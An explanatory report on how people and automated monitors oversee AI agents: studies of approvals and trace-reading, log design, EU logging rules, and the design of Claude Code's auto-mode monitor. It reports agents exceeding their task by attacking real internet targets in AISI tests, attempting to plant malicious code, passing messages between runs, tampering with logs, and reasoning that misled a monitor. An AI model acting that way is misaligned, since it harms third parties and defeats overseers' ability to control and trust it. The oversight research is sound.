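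*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, so at least a fifth did both. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% intervened over a risky or destructive command, although agents may attempt those less often.

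Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully didn't reliably review its actions carefully too. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to look less closely at the approval prompts they still got, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. These findings rely on developers' own reports, and people may not notice how little they read.

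Some evidence also suggests that people approve more of AI agents' work as they review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

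Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, since a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would keep inspecting just as closely. That argument is weak because a reviewer with good reason for trust might sensibly inspect less, and better code gives anyone less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved, and without that measure the two explanations predict much the same data.

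The present evidence suggests that both readings are partly right. Many experienced users do supervise their agents, but mainly to keep them on task. A developer may stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong module and, an hour later, approve a command that uploads a password file. Rising interruptions are therefore evidence that users watch whether the agent is on task, but little evidence that they would catch a dangerous action.

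#### What would separate the two readings

Anthropic could use data it already has to measure how often experienced users interrupt turns that contain a harmful action. If they interrupt 9% of all turns and also 9% of the harmful ones, their interruptions are unrelated to danger. If they interrupt half of the harmful turns before the damage is permanent, they are providing the kind of supervision that matters for safety. Following the same users over months would also show whether people change with experience or whether less cautious people are more likely to become heavy users.

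*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms collect evidence on whether human approval is real, including how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. Approval time is useful mainly when it is very short. A person who approves a long command in half a second hasn't read it, but a slow approval may only mean that the reviewer was away. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study took a median of 3.9 hours to respond to a code change in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, yet they wrote fewer comments in the later reviews.

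The same proposal includes a more decisive test, in which a firm plants requests to approve seriously wrong actions and blocks those actions before they take effect. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester, in a practice environment. Doing it on people's real projects, at random moments and with both new and experienced users, would directly measure how often people miss such requests and show whether that rate rises with the number of prompts. For users who have switched prompts off, the firm could show a fake deletion on the agent's screen and record whether they press stop. The planted tests would have to be rare, because people who expect one every hour will start looking for them.

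## How well people find errors in an agent's record of its steps

A person who reads an agent's trace can in principle spot a bad assumption or an invented figure that no approval prompt would reveal. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) presents three Microsoft Research studies of how often people do this. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents.

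They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its trace describes every action in text, summarizes each group of actions, and includes screenshots of the browser.

### Supervising three tasks at once

In the first study, each participant supervised three tasks at the same time. They could change the agent's plan, take over its browser or ask it to try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the results were:

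| Task | Wrong results | Main fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | An item was missing from the cart |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a price it couldn't find |

The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, all three items were in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have helped because the log was wrong, so the participant needed to look at the cart.

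In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Washington State residents pay a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived outside the state. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

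The wrong results therefore don't show how often people missed errors, because some people noticed a fault but couldn't fix it, and others noticed one but didn't mind. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. Another saw that it wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three ways to shorten the trace

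Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and hard to pick up again after doing something else. For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand, each linked to marked-up screenshots:

- a *flowchart* of the agent's main actions in order;
- a written answer with *citations*, in which clicking on a name or an action opened the supporting screenshot;
- a list of *requirements* that the answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

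Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one, and the full trace was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
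| Requirements | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the list of requirements, but they also spent about a third longer on it. Each display had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier tasks. The researchers also decided during the study to accept "insufficient information" as a response for some tasks.

Participants liked the full trace least of the four options, but ranked it first for checking an answer because of its detail. They ranked the flowchart last for checking.

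### Faster, but no better at catching errors

The final design combined the list of requirements with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the final design. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
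| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

*Hedges' g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which makes results measured in different units comparable:

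g = (difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation) × correction for small samples.

In the first row, the averages differ by 41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives 0.67. The correction reduces this to 0.65, and the minus sign means the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 out of 48 with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a miss rate of 46%. They also imply that the difference came from good answers, since participants wrongly rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

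#### What 12 people can show

The confidence interval for the effect on time includes zero, so the new display may not save any time, and the interval for the effect on people's confidence only just excludes zero. Both intervals may be too narrow, because the calculation treats judgements as independent even when they came from the same person.

The results also don't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. If a better display raised the share of errors caught from 54% to 75%, a study with 24 wrong answers per display would show a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

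A small study is better at showing how people make mistakes, because researchers can ask each participant to explain their judgements. In this study, the explanations suggest that the rise in misplaced confidence deserves a larger test. The researchers filled in the new display from the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reader saw a green tick beside it. The display could therefore repeat the mistake in the pizza log in a more persuasive form. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the extra confidence, but they didn't test a version without ticks.

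### The trade-off between detail and summary

The full trace contains the evidence needed to find many errors, but it has more text and screenshots than people want to read. A summary is easier to read but may leave out how the agent carried out each step. In the aquarium task, a sensible summary might be "find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits, compare with the annual passes". That process is sound, but the answer is wrong if the agent made up one of the prices.

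When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. This may be why the flowchart, which emphasized process the most, had the lowest detection rate. But people also struggled without the process. They opened the full trace eight times with the list of requirements, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citations.

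The final design was meant to avoid the trade-off by letting people move from a summary to the details behind it. Participants still chose which details to open, and they often checked the parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, while missing an error elsewhere. It is also hard to tell from a record of what the agent did what it failed to do. One participant could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent's search had been complete.

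In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose that a monitor show users the agent's consequential decisions, with the evidence for each, and leave out routine steps. For example, an agent analysing a survey might drop incomplete records, which changes whom the results describe. Users would have less to read but could still see the details of important choices, provided the monitor picks the right decisions.

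Researchers tested the method on eight AI models, not on people. It helped most of the models identify important decisions and find the evidence for them. But no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures on 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. If the monitor leaves out a decision, the user may have even less reason to look for it than with the full trace.

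### How developers check agents at work

People who use agents every day make their own compromises between reading everything and reading very little. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

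Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones. When it finished, they reviewed the code and ran tests. They rarely watched the agent work, probably because small jobs finished quickly.

When developers did notice trouble during a run, it was often because of an indirect sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. Correcting the agent midway was unreliable. One developer found that an agent didn't recover even when given the right information, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Corrections after the run also took a lot of work, because the agent might change other parts of the code while fixing one fault, and the developer then had to review everything again.

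To save time, developers in this study trusted the agent's plan and passing tests, the two shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues cite. They also skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

The last shortcut removes the check where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers. Their agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but less so if both misread the same ambiguous request.

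Developers used the shortcuts more for some kinds of work than for others. One read and approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing a prototype less carefully is reasonable, since the developer can throw it away.

The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because nobody checked the developers' work. The participants also had generous computing budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Developers whose agents run for an hour or more may watch them differently. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) adds direct observation of 19 developers, who supervised agents on their own projects for up to about 40 minutes. It describes their supervision as a series of stages and loops.

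### When the tests pass but the code is wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how risky it can be to rely on passing tests. Each of the 36 participants had six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a defect that the tests didn't catch in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

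Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
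| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, such as by inspecting the code directly. Of the 43 failures, 29 happened because the participant never checked anything specific to the requirements. They reran an example, for instance, or asked the agent to check its own work. In another five, the participant had evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

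Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide. Of the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated their checking as more thorough on the task they got right.

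Successful tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes and failed ones 5.8. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have revealed the defect. Participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%). An employer who judged oversight by keystrokes or clicks could therefore mistake careful reading for inactivity.

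Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more silent defects, but those with more experience of using agents did no better than the others. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Success rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Feedback may have taught them to look for hidden faults, but practice could also explain part of the rise. Seeing a visible failure may have had a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the 11 tasks came from six people.

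The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A precise test would also be harder to think of in real projects, which are much larger than a single Python function.

### Watching live and reading later

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people looking for errors in finished runs by three existing agents. Most read the history from the beginning until they found the error, then corrected it and had the agent redo the work that followed. Seven of the eight disliked having to check only at the end. Watching live would have spared them the search, but anyone who looked away could easily miss the error.

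When people check an agent's work at points along the way, each check covers fewer steps and an early error has less time to spread. In an experiment with 48 people, Zhou and colleagues found that such checks cut the time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. These results concern time and preference, so they don't establish that people miss fewer errors this way.

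People may see a problem as it happens and still not stop it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people use four forms of oversight on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often when oversight was based on a plan, but people weren't correspondingly better at intervening when they could see such an action. This fits the developers' habit of putting effort into planning, and suggests that a good plan helps mainly by preventing errors.

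Human involvement did seem to help in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a test of web designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. In the study, 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it to reject what the agent was doing. When a website had ticked a box in advance, for example, 33% of people working alone avoided the trap, compared with 80% of those overseeing the agent. Across the 16 designs, overseers did better on ten, equally well on four and worse on two.

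The agent itself accounts for part of this result. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People who oversaw it did better than those working alone on four of those five, so they may have helped when the agent needed a decision. Overseers also often rejected a run as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which has no consequences in an experiment but would leave the task unfinished at work. Each comparison had only about 11 people, so one person can change a percentage by nine points.

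Overseers avoided more of the manipulative designs but reported noticing fewer of them. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had selected and never saw the alternatives. Eight found it hard to switch between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the display changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

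None of these experiments compared people watching a run live with people reading its trace afterward, so they don't show which method catches more errors. Watching live seems better suited to catching actions that look wrong immediately. Someone reading the trace later has time to compare a price in the agent's answer with the original web page, as the aquarium task required.

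## Recording the intermediate steps

Anyone checking a price in an agent's answer against the original web page needs a record of which page the agent opened and what was on it. A *log* is a record to which software automatically adds an entry for each event. The trace an overseer sees is usually a selection from the log. People who test AI models call the full log of one run a *transcript*.

### What an entry should hold

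Suppose the tidying agent, here called tidy-1, had left the deletion to a helper agent called clean-2. Three entries in the log might look like this:

| Field | Entry 12 | Entry 13 | Entry 14 | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 14:00:40 | 14:00:41 | 14:00:43 | When did it happen, and is there still time to undo it? |
| Agent | tidy-1 | tidy-1 | clean-2 | Which agent did it? |
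| Instruction in force | User: "Tidy the project" | User: "Tidy the project" | tidy-1: "Delete the unused folder results_old" | What had someone asked for, and who? |
| Tool and arguments | Search the code for "results_old" | Start clean-2 | Delete the folder "results_old" | What exactly did the agent do? |
| Result | No matches | clean-2 started | 14 files deleted | What did the agent learn or change? |
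| Parent entry | 11 | 12 | 13 | Which step led to this one? |
| Approval | Not required | Not required | Allowed by a rule the developer set in March | Who permitted it? |

A developer who finds the folder missing can start at entry 14 and work backwards. The helper did what tidy-1 told it to. The user never called the folder unused, so tidy-1 must have added that word, apparently because its search of the code found no mention of the folder. The developer also learns that they had allowed deletions in advance, which is why they never saw a prompt.

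Without the instruction field, clean-2 would seem to have picked the folder itself, and without the approval field, the developer might assume they had clicked "allow" and forgotten. Recording what the approval prompt displayed also helps, since a person who saw only the name of a script didn't knowingly approve everything in it.

### Who writes the record

An agent can keep its own log and is well placed to describe what it was trying to do, but the log will contain the agent's mistakes. For example, the pizza agent listed three items in a cart that held two.

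The harness can record each tool call and response without relying on the agent's description. This record is better evidence of what the agent requested, but it may not show everything that followed. If the agent runs a script that changes a hundred files, the harness may record only the command that ran the script.

The system the agent acts on, such as a mail server or a database, can keep its own log of changes. However, this log doesn't include the agent's instructions, and if the agent uses the developer's account, the entries don't show which of them acted. An investigator can learn most by comparing this log with the harness's. If a change in the database has no matching tool call in the harness's log, either the harness failed to record something the agent did or someone else made the change.

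Some harnesses also record the reasoning that a model writes before each step. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly referred to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning.

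Anthropic (2026) later changed its assessment. Its researchers edited the evidence the models saw and reran them from different points in the transcripts. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when there were clearer signs that its environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what it wrote.

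Written reasoning is still worth recording, but investigators should treat it as a statement to check. The reruns also depended on a full record of what the models had read. A log of tool names alone would not have been enough.

### Linking entries from several agents

When one agent starts another, the two may write to separate logs on machines whose clocks differ by a few seconds. Sorting the entries by time could then put a deletion before the instruction to delete. Shared identifiers avoid this problem. Each entry records an identifier for the whole request, one for its own step, and one for the step that led to it.

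Trace Context, a web standard that the World Wide Web Consortium adopted in 2020, defines how programs pass these identifiers to one another. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, uses the same approach and has drafted conventions for AI agents. The conventions give standard names to events such as starting an agent or using a tool, so investigators can search logs from different products in the same way.

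OpenTelemetry still labelled these conventions as in development in 2025. The conventions make it optional to record instructions, tool arguments and results, which can be long or private. A log that follows them may therefore show that clean-2 used a deletion tool but not which folder it deleted.

Identifiers link agents only when the software passes them along. The OpenAI agents that found one another on an improvised message board would have appeared in such a system as hundreds of unrelated runs, and investigators would have had to read the messages to connect them.

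### Making changes to the log visible

An agent with access to its own log may be able to change it, as some agents did in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

One common protection is a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. Each log entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

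fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1).

If someone changes entry 13, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the fingerprints or cut off the last few entries. To guard against this, the harness can regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate system that the agent can't write to. An investigator can then check whether the log still produces the same fingerprint.

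A hash chain makes later changes visible, but it doesn't prevent them and can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. For example, it would have preserved the pizza agent's false list of items.

### How long to keep logs, and the cost to privacy

Problems sometimes go unnoticed for months. In August, after its July disclosure, Anthropic found a fourth incident of the same kind, which had happened in January. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, it would have lost the evidence.

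Keeping complete logs for years also carries risks, because they contain whatever the agent read, which may include private messages, customer records and passwords. If the tidying agent had opened the survey files before deleting them, the log would contain a copy of the answers. The developer would welcome that copy, but the company might have promised the people who filled in the survey that it would delete their answers after a year.

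An organisation can reduce this cost by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. For example, it might store the time, agent, tool and approval for two years, but the text of files and messages for only two months. It could also keep a fingerprint of each deleted file, which an investigator could use to check whether a recovered copy is the same file, but not to restore it. After two months, an investigator could still see what the agent did, but not everything it had read, and couldn't rerun the model from the same point in its work.

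Logs also record the overseer. Approval times, which can help to expose careless approvals, are also a detailed record of how a person works.

### What European law requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs of high-risk systems:

- Article 12 requires that these systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor it in use.
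- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must also monitor how the system operates and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

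The Act lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For an agent that screens job applicants, the Act sets a purpose for the log but doesn't require it to record the instruction in force or the parent step.

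These duties don't apply yet, because the July 2026 amendment postponed them, along with Article 14, to dates in 2027 and 2028. Technical standards could add the missing detail, but most are still unfinished.

Article 26 sets no deadline for reading a log, which also affects the Act's separate duty to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that such duties begin only when a company knows about the incident. A company that keeps perfect logs but never reads them may therefore have nothing to report.

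### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had full transcripts of its agents' work in July 2026, but it learned from another source that something was wrong.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on two simulated networks to test how well seven models could solve it. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to test the models at their most capable. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond their task in 10 of the runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations.

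| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's 34.5-hour timeline of that case.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic leaving one of the test systems. The team running the test started reading the agent's transcript within minutes and quickly found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI disabled access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre later that day. AISI contacted OpenAI on 3 August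 and published its report the next day.

The earliest actions therefore went undetected for up to three days, while the response took an hour. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring and that it had none designed to watch the test as it ran. The transcripts contained evidence of the agents' behaviour from the start, but nothing was checking them for it.

People outside AISI prevented the worst outcome. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public warned others about it while the agent was still active. The maintainer was in the loop and, unlike the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, maintainers expect some outside contributions to be bad. AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

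#### What the transcripts revealed afterwards

AISI reviewed all 122 runs over the following hours and days, using automated scans and expert reading. The transcripts helped explain why the agents had gone beyond their task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents that had the instructions they needed also went beyond the task. An investigator could make that comparison only with a record of the instructions used in each run.

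The review also found links between runs that were supposed to be separate. One agent had left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Someone reading only a later transcript might not have known where the messages came from.

It was unclear from the transcripts whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. To study this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

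AISI then had to check for similar incidents that had gone unnoticed. About 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, had been scanned by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), which summarises AISI's technical report. At 15 seconds a message, one person would need almost 17,000 hours to read them all, or about nine years of full-time work.

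#### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October, after it tightened limits on internet access, reviewed how it designs tests, and added real-time monitoring meant to flag or block actions outside the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

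For some actions, the limits on access may matter more than the monitoring, because they work even when a monitor fails to recognise what an agent is doing. But limits that are too tight would make the tests less realistic, because AISI gave agents internet access to let them download tools and work as a human attacker would.

### Tools that search and summarise transcripts

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages of text, a volume typical of organisations that test agents. In an early case study, AISI analysed 6,390 of the transcripts and found problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. An average score would hide these problems, because an agent fails a task whether it refuses or can't do it.

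The simplest tool is a text search, which quickly finds every transcript containing a particular command or web address but misses anything worded differently. An AI model can instead read each transcript and answer a question about it, such as whether the agent did something its instructions prohibited. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used AI reviewers to look for agents that cheated on tests, because it had too many transcripts for people to read.

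Other tools help people read transcripts. Transect, an open-source tool that AISI released in 2026, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. This check matters because a summary can repeat the agent's own account of what it did.

An AI reviewer's answers depend on how the question is worded, so its users need to test it before relying on it. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes guidance in which evaluators design a scanner, then check its results and revise it repeatedly as needed. Some examples in the guidance use Inspect Scout, a tool AISI built with Meridian Labs. If people label 200 transcripts by hand, for instance, they can measure the scanner's miss rate and false alarm rate on those before running it on 200,000. They should then test the final version on new transcripts, because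 a scanner revised to fit the first 200 will look more accurate on those than it is.

#### What the searches miss

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how such tools can fail. For its July disclosure, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. An AI agent that helped with the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests in which Claude had access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation, and they contained the fourth incident. Reading the scanned transcripts more accurately wouldn't have uncovered this incident, because the scan didn't include the transcripts that contained it.

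Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That the search found all four known incidents is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. They were also a fairly easy test, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. The first stage looked for internet access, so it could have missed an agent that damaged only internal systems.

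Reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts wouldn't establish how many incidents were missed either. If someone read 3,000 at random and found no incident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean about 470,000 incidents among the 472 million unflagged transcripts. Planting invented incidents in the collection would give a better estimate of the miss rate, provided they resembled real ones.

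The second failure was one of judgement. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read transcripts after a run would have caught the three original incidents. They would have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues warn of the same danger.

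One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a partial remedy. When the researchers gave individual tool results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. A reviewer could therefore read the results before the agent's explanation of them. This would probably also cause false alarms, since many harmless actions look suspicious out of context.

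### Reading the log in time

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as the ability to track what agents do during use and, after an incident, to understand what happened. A good log is enough for much of the second task, because investigators can use it to reconstruct events and establish who gave an instruction or approved a step. It also provides real cases for testing monitors, as Anthropic's transcripts did.

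For the first task, a person or program has to read the log before the intervention window closes. A developer who reads entry 14 the morning after the tidying run can learn which agent deleted the folder, on whose instruction and under which rule, but by then the backup is gone. A program that checked each entry as the harness wrote it could raise an alarm within seconds, but without a backup even that would be too late to recover the folder.

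## Automated monitors that stop an action or call a person

A folder that has no backup can be saved only if a person or a program blocks the deletion before it runs. Several AI developers now use automated monitors to do this. Anthropic has published enough about the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode to trace how it handles an action.

### From proposed action to verdict

In auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, most actions never reach the monitor. The agent can read and search files without a check because neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the developer can see and reverse those edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies. The monitor checks almost everything else, including typed commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files outside the folder, and requests to start helper agents.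 Users can write rules to exempt more actions, but auto mode suspends rules that would let nearly any command through.

In the tidying run, the search at step 12 would not have gone to the monitor, but the deletion at step 13 would have, assuming the agent deleted the folder with a typed command.

The monitor is a language model that checks each action once or twice. In the first, fast check, it answers only yes or no to whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the answer is yes, the model rereads the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. This slower check takes more computation, but most actions don't need it.

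Both checks use the same criteria. More than twenty default rules describe actions to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or switching off logging. A few exceptions allow routine work, such as installing software the project already lists. The model also checks the action against the user's request, and should treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The monitor should block this because the job could belong to someone else.

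### What the monitor reads

The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the monitor that a deletion is safe or that the user implicitly agreed to it. The harness also removes tool results, so instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the monitor directly. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to any that seem to contain such instructions.

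As a result, the monitor at step 13 would have a record of the agent's search for "results_old", but not of the empty result or the folder's contents. Anthropic tested two alternatives. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the monitor worse at catching overreach, perhaps because the agent's account then influenced it more. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

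Helper agents complicate this arrangement because their instructions come from another agent but look like a user's. In the log example, tidy-1 told clean-2 to delete the unused folder "results_old". A monitor that read only clean-2's record would find a direct request for the deletion. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when tidy-1 sends it, because the monitor can still compare it with the user's request, "Tidy the project". When the helper finishes, the monitor also reviews its actions and can attach a warning to its results.

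### After a refusal

When a monitor blocks an action, the harness normally tells the agent first, giving the reason and instructing it to respect the block and look for a safer route. Anthropic chose this because false alarms would otherwise keep halting long tasks. If an agent takes 160 steps, the median for Claude Opus 5.5 in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, and each step has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the run has a 47% chance of at least one. An agent that can try something else usually needs only one extra attempt after a false alarm.

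The harness stops the agent and calls the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If there is no user to ask, the harness ends the run.

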